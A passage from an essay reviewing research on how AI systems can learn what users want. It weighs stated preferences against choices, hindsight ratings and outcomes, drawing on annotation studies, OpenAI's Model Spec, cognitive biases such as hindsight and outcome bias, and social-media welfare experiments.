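This result was exploratory, and the software that searched the comments missed about four in five requests. It still suggests that "Do you want shorter answers?" is more useful to ask than "How important is helpfulness to you?" Ellis and Huang's experiment also supports this, since well-written descriptions of people's preferences predicted their choices about as well as earlier choices did.

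Better questions made little practical difference in PRISM, however. A model with no information about individual tastes correctly predicted which of two answers a participant would score higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the participant's comments raised this by 0.13 percentage points, and adding their stated priorities did not raise it. Feature weights learned from the participant's earlier scores didn't help either, so these results don't favor watching people over asking them. With only about six conversations per person, neither approach added much. A better model of what participants like in general improved accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

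### Answers without an opinion behind them

Sometimes a person has no preference to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People without an opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the ratings used to train AI contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should test for them before deciding how to combine people's ratings.

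| What to test | What researchers do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stability over time | Repeat the same question in a later session | The person has no opinion |
| Wording | Ask an equivalent question in other words | The person made up an opinion on the spot |
| Order | Change the order of the options | The person answered with little effort |
| Shared meaning | Compare different people's answers to several questions about one quality | People understand the quality differently |

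An opinion made up on the spot can still reflect a preference, unlike a non-attitude, which contains none. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably use it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in an existing dataset, PRISM, and found 44 cases in which someone had scored identical answers to the same message at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as opinions made up on the spot. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude because they could not think of a preference that would explain it. But participants were scoring competing answers to the same message, so a stock greeting may have seemed fine on one occasion and dull beside a warmer one on another.

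In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers judged three pairs of requests to be equivalent, and 16.7% of the pairs of ratings for these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Again, the result depends on what the researchers counted as equivalent. One of the three pairs asked which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually hold and where its chief executive went to college, which are different questions, though both are harmless.

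The inconsistent answers also leaned toward harmless. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. This can easily happen in small groups. If five people call a request harmless and four call it harmful, removing two inconsistent people from the five leaves a four-to-three majority for harmful.

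Developers who expect errors to cancel out as they collect more ratings should therefore be worried. But while the 18.6% figure shows how much the verdicts depend on who remains in the sample, it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. Filtering might also favor people with extreme views. Someone who rates almost everything 95 out of 100 has little room to contradict herself, which may explain part of the link between consistency and harsher ratings.

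Filtering out inconsistent users is less useful when an AI has to predict what one person wants, because a developer can't replace her with someone more consistent. Testing her answers can still show which ones to check the AI's predictions against. If she rates the same draft 20 one week and 80 the next, neither rating is good evidence that the AI's prediction was wrong.

### Errors that stay the same

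Consistency tests can't detect an error that a person makes every time. An annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive. Her ratings will be stable and may express a real preference, but not the one the developer meant to ask about. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understand a question and comparing patterns of answers across groups. These methods can reveal differences in meaning, but they don't help if everyone shares the same mistake.

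Changing the wording catches more than repeating a question does, but not everything. Suppose again that each answer combines what a person wants (w), a recurring error (b) and passing noise (e), but that each wording produces its own recurring error. Her answers to two versions of a question are then

y₁ = w + b₁ + e₁ and y₂ = w + b₂ + e₂.

The difference between her answers is (b₁ − b₂) + (e₁ − e₂), so the test detects only the part of the recurring error that changes with the wording. Suppose her true rating is 60, and the two versions push it up by 10 and 25 points, so she answers 70 and 85. The 15-point gap reveals a problem, but the average of her answers, 77.5, is still 17.5 points too high. If both versions push her rating up by 25 points, she answers 85 both times and the test detects no error.

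A researcher needs evidence from outside the survey to find such an error. Ghafouri and colleagues list the ability to predict actual choices among the signs of a genuine preference, but none of their experiments compares ratings with choices. Adding that comparison would mean using revealed preference to check self-reports. The case for improving self-reports is therefore a stronger argument for relying on them most of the time than for doing without other checks.

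### How OpenAI's models should treat instructions

Developers can't wait for researchers to settle how reliable self-reports are, because their models have to act on users' requests now. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but models should also understand people's intentions in situations the instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that past conversations and memories should inform this understanding.

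Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In the passage's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

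This policy lies between the two views. The model may use evidence other than the instruction to predict what the user would want on reflection, but it must then check the prediction with her. Her answer is another self-report, though a better-informed one.

A model can have good reason to follow people's instructions even if those instructions don't accurately reflect what they want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which was written about an earlier version of the spec, OpenAI justified following instructions by appealing to human autonomy. It argued that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. That argument would still apply if people often asked for things they later regretted. The document also treated inferred preferences differently from explicit instructions. A model could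 adjust its tone to what a user seemed to like, but it could give up its default objectivity only if the user explicitly told it to.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The angry email is also fairly easy, because most people would accept a warning before sending one. The users who told Claude that a message "wasn't me" are a harder case. A model would have had little reason to single them out beforehand, and if it warned everyone about possible regret, it would mostly interrupt people who had nothing to regret.

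## Whether people judge better afterwards

In its example of the angry email, OpenAI assumes that a user's later regret is some evidence of what she had wanted. It might be, because by the next day she has seen the reply. But she has also slept, calmed down and forgotten part of what made her angry. If she now calls the email a mistake, that may be because of what she has learned or because she is calmer.

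A hindsight rating can't separate these explanations on its own. A delayed re-rating can help, because it repeats the question after the same interval without any news of the outcome. Suppose people rate some advice when they receive it and again two weeks later, and a coin flip decides who finds out in between how it turned out. Then

effect of knowing the outcome = average change among those who found out − average change among those who did not.

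If ratings fall by 12 points in the first group and by 4 in the second, the news accounts for 8 of the 12 points. The studies of hindsight ratings described earlier lacked this comparison. Neither Liang and colleagues' study nor the study of the browser extension BITE randomized who would learn the outcome. Even this comparison would show only how far the news moved people's judgements, not whether it improved them.

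### Answers that change without any news

The kidney experiment by Keswani and colleagues shows roughly how much people's judgements change when they learn nothing new. Participants made 60 choices between patients in each session, with up to three days between sessions. Six cases came up twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the details so that people would not recognise them. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, their number of children and their past violent crimes.

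People who changed their answers to these repeated cases may have been careless or may have changed their minds. To look for lasting changes, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less a person's two models agreed, though the link was weak (a correlation of −0.12). About 150 participants had stable answers and models, and they tended to rely increasingly on the factor that mattered most to them. A similar number were unstable in both respects and kept changing how much weight they gave each factor. AI models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable participants than for the stable ones.

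Participants who came to rely on one factor may have worked out what they care about, which would be a reason to trust their later answers, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would be a reason to distrust them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. But Nisbett and Wilson taught researchers to doubt people's accounts of their own reasons.

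Comparing how often someone contradicts herself within a session and between sessions can help distinguish inconsistency from change, without asking anyone for explanations. If both rates are 15%, she is probably just inconsistent. If she contradicts herself 3% of the time within a session but 15% between sessions, something about her has changed between sessions. The rates of 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues report combine repetition within and between sessions.

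General statements about what one wants seem to last longer. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset in November 2023, and 530 of the original 1,500 took part in September 2025. Many had gained experience with language models in between. The share who used them every day had risen from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19% to 2%. In 2023 each person had written a few sentences about how an AI should behave. When they saw their statement again, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

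This figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were. Participants read the old statement before judging it, and agreeing took less effort than thinking the question through again. The choice blindness experiments are another reason for caution. A stricter test would have people write a new statement before seeing the old one, or secretly give some of them a stranger's statement to see how many endorsed that too. Also, 46.8% of participants edited their statement. The edits averaged 121 characters, about the length of a sentence, in statements of only two to five sentences, though Kirk and colleagues call the edits small.

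PRISM-X includes a better test of whether the old preferences had lasted. Kirk and colleagues trained one AI model on everyone's ratings from 2023 and another that also learned from each participant's own ratings. Participants talked to these models without knowing which was which, and rated them 4.3 and 5.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the model without this training. The 2023 ratings therefore still helped predict what people would like, although part of the advantage came from longer answers. Each participant's own ratings added only about 1.5 points, which is little evidence that individual tastes had lasted.

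People's judgements can also be inconsistent without any delay between them. Participants in PRISM-X both scored and ranked the four models after each set of conversations, and they ranked their highest-scored model first only 69% of the time. If a third of users changed their favourite after a month, a developer would need to check how many would do so within a few minutes before attributing the changes to the delay.

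### Outcomes that look obvious in hindsight

Learning an outcome changes people's memory of how likely it seemed, an effect called *hindsight bias*. The classic evidence comes from *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some were told that a particular outcome had occurred, which was usually false, and others were not told what had happened. A group that was not told gave a British victory a 34% chance, while students who were told that the British had won gave it a 57% chance.

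Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and the supposed outcome seemed more likely in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. When he told another group of students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still raised its probability by 9.2 points. People also misremember predictions they actually made. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants in a related study estimated the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they thought had happened.

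This bias makes an AI's prediction look worse when things go badly and better when they go well. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that someone will want to ask her boss for a raise, and she asks, believing she has a good chance. If the boss refuses, she may decide that the refusal was obvious from the start and that the AI should have known she wouldn't want to try. If the boss agrees, she may credit the AI with insight into her situation that it didn't have.

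The replication record is mixed but mostly favourable. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science organisation's database, lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's experiments. In the success, Chen and others (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome, although a pooled analysis gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failure may rest on the same data, since it also examined symptoms of depression and its summary reports the result in nearly the same words. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that Chen's team also replicated a related experiment from 1977, with 608 people. Hindsight bias is probably real, but its size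 seems to vary with the people and the material.

Hindsight bias can also be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a finding by Groß, Kreis and others (2023). Participants estimated numerical facts, then learned the correct values for other items of the same kind. They remembered their original estimates as more accurate than they had been, but they also became better at estimating new items. Similarly, learning how her boss reacts to requests may help a user judge the next request while making it harder for her to judge whether the AI was right about the last one.

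### Good decisions with bad results

Even people who know the exact odds can judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would probably relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Students gave the decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes ought to count, seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias anyway.

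This *outcome bias* has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart-surgery case to 692 people. Each person read about only one outcome, so they could not aim for consistency across outcomes. The effect was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations depending on who had made the decision. It was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

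Outcome bias is a problem mainly when everyone already knew the odds. Baron and Hershey point out that results are informative when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide them. In Liang and colleagues' shop, for example, only the chatbot could see the product table, so finding out that the television lacked 8K was good evidence that the advice had been bad.

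Imagine an AI that invests for 1,000 people. It predicts that each of them would accept a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining $100 and a 10% chance of losing $200, and it takes the gamble for them. The prediction is correct for 950 of them. Suppose everyone who wins says the AI was right about them, and everyone who loses says it was wrong.

| | Win, and say the AI was right | Lose, and say the AI was wrong |
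|---|---|---|
| 950 people who wanted the gamble | 855 | 95 |
| 50 people who did not | 45 | 5 |

Only five of the 100 complaints concern a real misprediction, and 45 of the 50 people the AI got wrong do not complain. Real people would not judge this crudely, but outcome bias pushes their ratings in the same direction.

*Averaging over many cases* removes the luck of a single result. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, and participants rated his decision from −30 to 30. They gave it 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Weighted by the odds, the average is 0.8 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 6.5 = 4.7. But an average of these ratings still doesn't measure whether people wanted the gamble. In the investment example, 90% of people approve, and 90% would still approve if half of them had never wanted it. A long shot that people are glad to take, such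 as a 20% chance of winning $1,000 against an 80% chance of losing $50, would get only 20% approval. Averages also don't show which individuals the AI misjudged.

Recording the odds beforehand protects against hindsight bias, because a user who thinks she always expected to lose can look up what she wrote. The record can also be used to check the AI's forecasts. If the gambles are independent and the AI's 90% is right, between about 880 and 920 of the 1,000 people should win. If only 700 do, the AI overstated their chances. However, recording the odds doesn't prevent outcome bias, since Baron and Hershey's participants could see the odds and still showed it. Recording whether each person would accept the gamble at those odds could identify the 50 who did not want it, but their answers would again be stated preferences.

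*Showing the result of the untaken option* is useful when a bad result might have happened anyway. An investor whose shares fell by 10% will judge the choice differently if the alternative fell by 30%. People often can't make this comparison themselves. The developers in METR's study, for example, misjudged their speed even after finishing their tasks. But the result of the untaken option also depends on luck. When the man in Baron and Hershey's experiment took the certain $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Across the gambles tested, the result of the untaken option shifted ratings by 5.0 points on average, about half as much as the result of the chosen one (9.9). Showing people the range of results that each option could have produced, as a simulator can, would be safer.

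### Remembering an experience

Many of the things an AI might recommend, such as a holiday or a course of treatment, go on for some time, and people have to judge them as a whole from memory. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience mostly by its most intense moment and its last one. Its length has little influence, which psychologists call *duration neglect*.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues tested this with cold water. In a short trial, 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so. When they then chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one, which ended better but included all the pain of the short one and more.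 Among the 21 students who had clearly felt the pain ease, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

Whether the students chose wrongly depends on when they are asked what they want. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake, and argue that after 60 seconds the students would have taken a dry towel over another half-minute in the water. An AI that predicted a student would prefer the short trial would have been right about what he wanted while his hand was in the water, but wrong about what he later chose.

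The pattern also appears in medicine. Kahneman and colleagues report that in a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, the length of the procedure did not significantly affect how patients judged it, either immediately afterwards or a month later. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, 2003) describes a trial with 682 patients in which doctors briefly left the instrument in place at the end of half the procedures, and those patients remembered the experience as slightly less unpleasant. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, had already asked whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain in this way. An AI that plans unpleasant but necessary tasks faces the same question if its developer scores it by later ratings, because a gentle ending raises those ratings even when it adds to the total discomfort.

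Later ratings are therefore likely to be too harsh on a good fortnight's holiday that ended with a cancelled flight, and too kind to a dull one with a splendid last evening. They would also barely change if an AI made a tedious task twice as long. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a strong correlation of 0.58 between the peak and end of an experience and people's later evaluations, with essentially no effect of duration. However, the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well. Good experiences tend to have good peaks and endings, so judging by those may do little harm in ordinary cases. The cold-water experiment shows what can happen when someone designs an experience whose ending is a poor guide to its total. Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on judgements of well-being depended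 on whether the question was general or specific, which suggests that better questions could reduce them.

People's memories are also distorted in favour of whatever they chose. In a study published in 2000, Mara Mather, Eldar Shafir and Marcia Johnson had people choose between pairs of options, such as two job candidates, that each had good and bad features. When participants later tried to remember which features belonged to which option, they tended to attribute good features to the option they had picked and bad features to the one they had rejected. Linda Henkel and Mather found the same pattern in 2007 and showed that it depends on what people believe they chose. When the researchers misled participants about their earlier choice, the participants' memories favoured the option they had not picked.

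*Choice-supportive memory* would make an AI's prediction look better over time if the user followed it. Someone who accepted an AI's choice of flat may forget that the other one had more light. After a disappointment, this works against outcome bias, but the two won't necessarily cancel out. The cold-water experiment may contain an example. After choosing, students on average rated the long trial as less painful overall, and six of them said it had been shorter. Kahneman and colleagues think the students chose the long trial because they remembered it as less painful, but since the researchers asked for these comparisons after the choice, the students may also have adjusted their memories to justify the choice.

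### Being glad about the life one has

All these biases concern errors of fact or memory, but the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes a problem that would remain even if people remembered everything perfectly. Her paper *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009) examines the familiar practice of choosing an option because you will later be glad you chose it. This seems sensible when someone who can't choose between working and going to the cinema decides to work because she will be glad tomorrow that she did. Harman contrasts this with an example from Derek Parfit, in which a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking about having a child now. If she has the child, she will love it and be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that she should have a child at fourteen.

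It is reasonable for the mother to later prefer the life that contains her child, because she loves this particular child, and Harman does not say that this preference is irrational or mistaken. But her love is a result of the decision, so it could not have been a reason for it. If she had waited and had a different child, she would have been glad about that instead. Predicted gladness is a good guide to a decision only when the gladness reflects something that was already true, for example that the work was worth doing.

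The same objection applies to hindsight ratings. Suppose an AI predicts that someone would rather move to Lisbon than to Leeds, and she goes. A year later she has friends in Lisbon and can't imagine living anywhere else. Write V(city | life) for how much she values a city after living a particular life. It may be true both that

V(Lisbon | Lisbon) > V(Leeds | Lisbon) and V(Leeds | Leeds) > V(Lisbon | Leeds).

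She would then confirm either prediction after living with it, so her rating can't be used to tell which city she wanted when the AI made its prediction. People form many more attachments of this kind through a job, a city or a partner than through a television. Harman's argument also implies that regret is more informative than gladness in such cases, because someone who regrets a move despite the friends she has made must have a strong reason, though that reason could still be bad luck.

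People can also stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called the results *adaptive preferences*, after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum similarly worried that people in severe poverty may report being satisfied because they have learned to expect little. If an AI never shows a user jobs in another field because it predicts that she wouldn't want them, she may eventually agree. Her agreement wouldn't be evidence that the prediction was right, because the prediction would have helped cause it. Elster suggested checking whether the preference changes when the missing option becomes available. If she loses her new preference as soon as someone offers her such a job, she had probably adapted to not having the choice, whereas a preference based on something she learned about the work should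 survive the offer.

Economists and lawyers have had a similar argument about policy. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that governments and companies arrange choices to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". The economist Robert Sugden objected that this test doesn't specify when people should judge or in what frame of mind. A cafeteria customer may take cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is, and be content each time. Thaler and Sunstein assume that she has an underlying true preference, which she would reveal with full information and complete self-control. Sugden sees no psychological evidence that such a preference exists.

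Sunstein's 2018 reply distinguishes three situations. Sometimes people already know what they want, as when a driver uses satellite navigation to reach an address. The test is easy to apply then. Sometimes they have a problem with self-control and would welcome help. And sometimes they would be happy with several outcomes, or the arrangement shapes what they later prefer. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't give a single answer in the last situation. He suggests examining people's welfare directly, or finding out what informed people choose when they have to decide for themselves.

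The 8K television is similar to the driver's address, while the angry email is a problem of self-control. The test gives no single answer for the move to Lisbon. Sugden remained unconvinced even about self-control, because someone who says she ought to eat less cake has not asked anyone to steer her away from it. He would rather give people a wide range of opportunities and let them choose. An AI that followed this advice would describe both cities and let the user decide, without trying to work out which one she would be happier to have chosen.

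## Whether choices and outcomes show what people want

A researcher who treats a user's choice between two cities as the right answer has to know whether the user really wants the city she chose, because a choice is evidence of what someone wants only if that person tends to choose what they want. An AI that describes both cities and lets the user decide doesn't have to know this.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that condition. They describe a person with two functions. The *reward function* R says how much she wants each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result:

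p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behavior, π. If a dinner guest always declines dessert, at least three combinations of a want and a way of deciding fit that behavior equally well.

| What she wants | R(decline) | R(accept) | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go without dessert | 1 | 0 | Picks the option with the higher score |
| To have dessert | −1 | 0 | Picks the option with the lower score |
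| Neither more than the other | 0 | 0 | Declines whatever the scores are |

All three predict that she will decline tomorrow. Nothing she does can refute the idea that she wants dessert and always picks the option she wants less, although it seems absurd. If she accepts a pear the next evening, the observer can add that she wanted to refuse it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An AI could therefore predict all her choices correctly and still conclude that she wants the opposite of what she wants.

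When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the guest's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The three accounts in the table are hardly any longer than that, because once a program lists what she does, a few more lines can add that she wants exactly this, that she wants the opposite and chooses badly, or that she wants nothing. A realistic account needs more lines to say that she loves cake, that she is watching her weight, and how often she eats the cake anyway.

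Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer, but they don't prove it. Even if it were short, reversing both her wants and her way of deciding would give an opposite account of about the same length. They also point out that people judge each other's wants every day and often agree. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and how they go wrong, which people could not have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that the rest can be worked out from a few such assumptions and enough data.

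### What each assumption costs

The usual assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people mostly choose what they want and that their errors are random. This rules out people who deliberately choose against their own wants and people whose wants don't affect their choices. But it also counts any error a person makes every time as a preference. If a dinner guest wants dessert but always declines it because she is shy, the model will treat her refusals as evidence that she dislikes dessert, and data from more dinners will only make that estimate more certain.

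A researcher can instead list the known biases and estimate them together with the preferences. If the guest turns down dessert when she orders in advance but accepts it when the trolley arrives, short-sightedness explains the pattern better than random error does. This method works only for biases on the list, and their strength varies in ways that are hard to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

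The researcher could also ask her. An answer like "I'd love some, but I'm trying to lose weight" would rule out shyness. But speech is behaviour too, so the proof also applies to a guest who loves cake and always gives a false reason for refusing it. To use her answer, the researcher has to assume that she is usually honest and usually right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson questioned whether people are right about themselves, so a researcher who adopts revealed preference to avoid introspection may have to rely on it anyway.

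### A bowl of potato chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. The paper models a person as two selves. The impulsive "system 1" takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it. Otherwise, the far-sighted "system 2" decides whether to go on, knowing that system 1 may take over again.

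Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to a feed of posts or videos. Each item takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. It is worth v on average to system 2 until system 2 has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, there is a probability q that system 2 still wants more and a probability p that system 1 carries on regardless. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and p/(1 − p) more after she has had enough, so

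net value of a visit = v/(1 − q) − W × [1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)].

With v = 3 and W = 1, four feeds compare as follows.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0.5) | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| More satisfying (q = 0.9, p = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.9) | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more tempting (q = 0.8, p = 0.95) | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

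A platform that judged feeds by the length of visits would choose the tempting feed over the satisfying one, even if it cared only about its users. If it then made the feed even more tempting, her system 2 would foresee a loss from visiting, and she would stop. The platform would see her use climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

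Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2 represents what she really wants, but their model doesn't establish it. Sugden would object that the person who enjoys the chips is just as real as the one who regrets them. Some choices do support Kleinberg and colleagues' view. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, describes an experiment in which 89% of people given an optional tool for limiting their own social media use used it without being paid to. They spent less time on social media and were willing to pay to keep the tool afterwards. People willing to pay to restrict their own later choices evidently don't regard those choices as the best guide to what they want.

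### Choices that people misread or don't think about

How an organisation presents a choice can affect people's decisions as much as what they want. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported on an American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. About 86% took part, compared with about half of those hired in the year before, who had to sign up. Both groups were free to join or leave. They were hired only months apart, so it is unlikely that the later group was far keener to save.

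Real payment doesn't prevent misunderstandings either. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) asked people to price a card that they could exchange for $2 in cash. The study used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a random draw sets the price, so people do best by stating their true value. The prices they named did not reliably match $2, and Cason and Plott conclude that some people had misunderstood the task. Someone who thinks she will receive whatever price she names has a reason to ask for more, say $3. If the draw then offers $2.50, she keeps a card worth 50 cents less. A researcher who didn't know the card's value might conclude that she had become attached to it and mark an AI's correct prediction of $2 as wrong.

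*Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) broadly replicated the errors. Economists still disagree about whether people mistake the task for an ordinary auction or choose more or less at random when it gets too hard. Researchers can guard against both problems by including something of known value, such as the $2 card, and checking who prices it correctly.

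Sometimes people understand the choice but have little reason to think about it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, each new choice had a 1 in 52 chance of counting, so a subject who picked a lottery worth a dollar less to her than the other lost about 2 cents on average. If her time is worth $12 an hour, ten seconds of thought costs her more than 3 cents. A sensible person might hurry, which would make her choices weaker evidence of her taste for risk.

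### Choosing with the algorithm in mind

People can also mislead a system by choosing with its future recommendations in mind, if its design doesn't account for this. Sarah Cen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a music player. Participants who heard that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who heard that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half said they tried to steer algorithms in everyday life, and some said they ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of the same.

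Suppose a viewer would enjoy a reality show tonight at 5 points and a documentary at 4. If she watches the reality show, the service will recommend dozens more, which would annoy her by 3 points. She picks the documentary, because the reality show is worth only 5 − 3 = 2 points to her overall. An AI that predicted the reality show would be marked wrong, even though it was right about what she would enjoy more tonight. Her choice expresses a preference about her future recommendations.

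Ellis and Huang avoided this problem by keeping the scoring secret. A commercial assistant that openly learns from its users can't do the same, and the users who understand it best have the most reason to choose strategically.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues applied several checks to the same people. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and used real offers to find out how much each would need to be paid to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median was $100 and the mean was $180. Of the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group.

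Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent some of that time with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their subjective well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using the Facebook app 22% less than the comparison group. They also asked for up to 14% less money to give it up for another four weeks.

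Imagine an AI that had predicted, for each of these people, "She wants to stay on Facebook."

| Check | Result | Verdict on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Price before leaving | Median of $100 for four weeks | Right, and she wants it a good deal |
| Well-being after leaving | Up by 0.09 standard deviations | Wrong, since she is slightly better off without it |
| Use and price afterwards | 22% less use, price up to 14% lower | Right, but she wants it less than she thought |

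The disagreement is smaller than it looks. An effect of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. It also applies only to people who had asked for less than $102 to give up Facebook. The people who valued Facebook most weren't in the randomized comparison, and they might have been unhappier without it.

The later choices are the most interesting result because people made them after experiencing both options. Allcott and colleagues take them as a sign that the usual measures may overstate how much Facebook benefits its users. But after a 14% reduction, someone who had asked for $100 would still ask for $86, so people still valued Facebook after a month without it. It is also unclear why they asked for less. They may have learned that they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or they may have lost the habit and found other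 things to do, as someone who moves to Lisbon comes to prefer her life there.

People who left Facebook also knew less about the news. Someone who values being informed could reasonably want to return even if she knew she would feel slightly worse.

### Paying to stay on a platform one wishes did not exist

A choice also depends on what everyone else is doing. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, again with real money at stake. On average, TikTok users had to be paid $55 to give it up for four weeks while everyone else kept using it, but they would pay $24 to have it switched off for all participating students at their university, including themselves. Instagram users had to be paid $47 to give it up alone and would pay $6 to have it switched off for all participants.

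Both choices are genuine, and they don't contradict each other. Being the only student without TikTok is worse than having it, but many students would rather nobody had it. Among Instagram users who wished nobody in their network had it, three-quarters said they stayed mainly for fear of missing out. An AI that learned only from a student's daily use would predict that she wants TikTok, and couldn't learn that she would pay for nobody to have it.

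The students' valuations did not match their answers to a direct question. Of the TikTok users, 60% put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Both measures could be right, because four weeks without TikTok on one campus is different from a world in which it never existed. But the mismatch shows how much the answer depends on the exact alternative people are offered.

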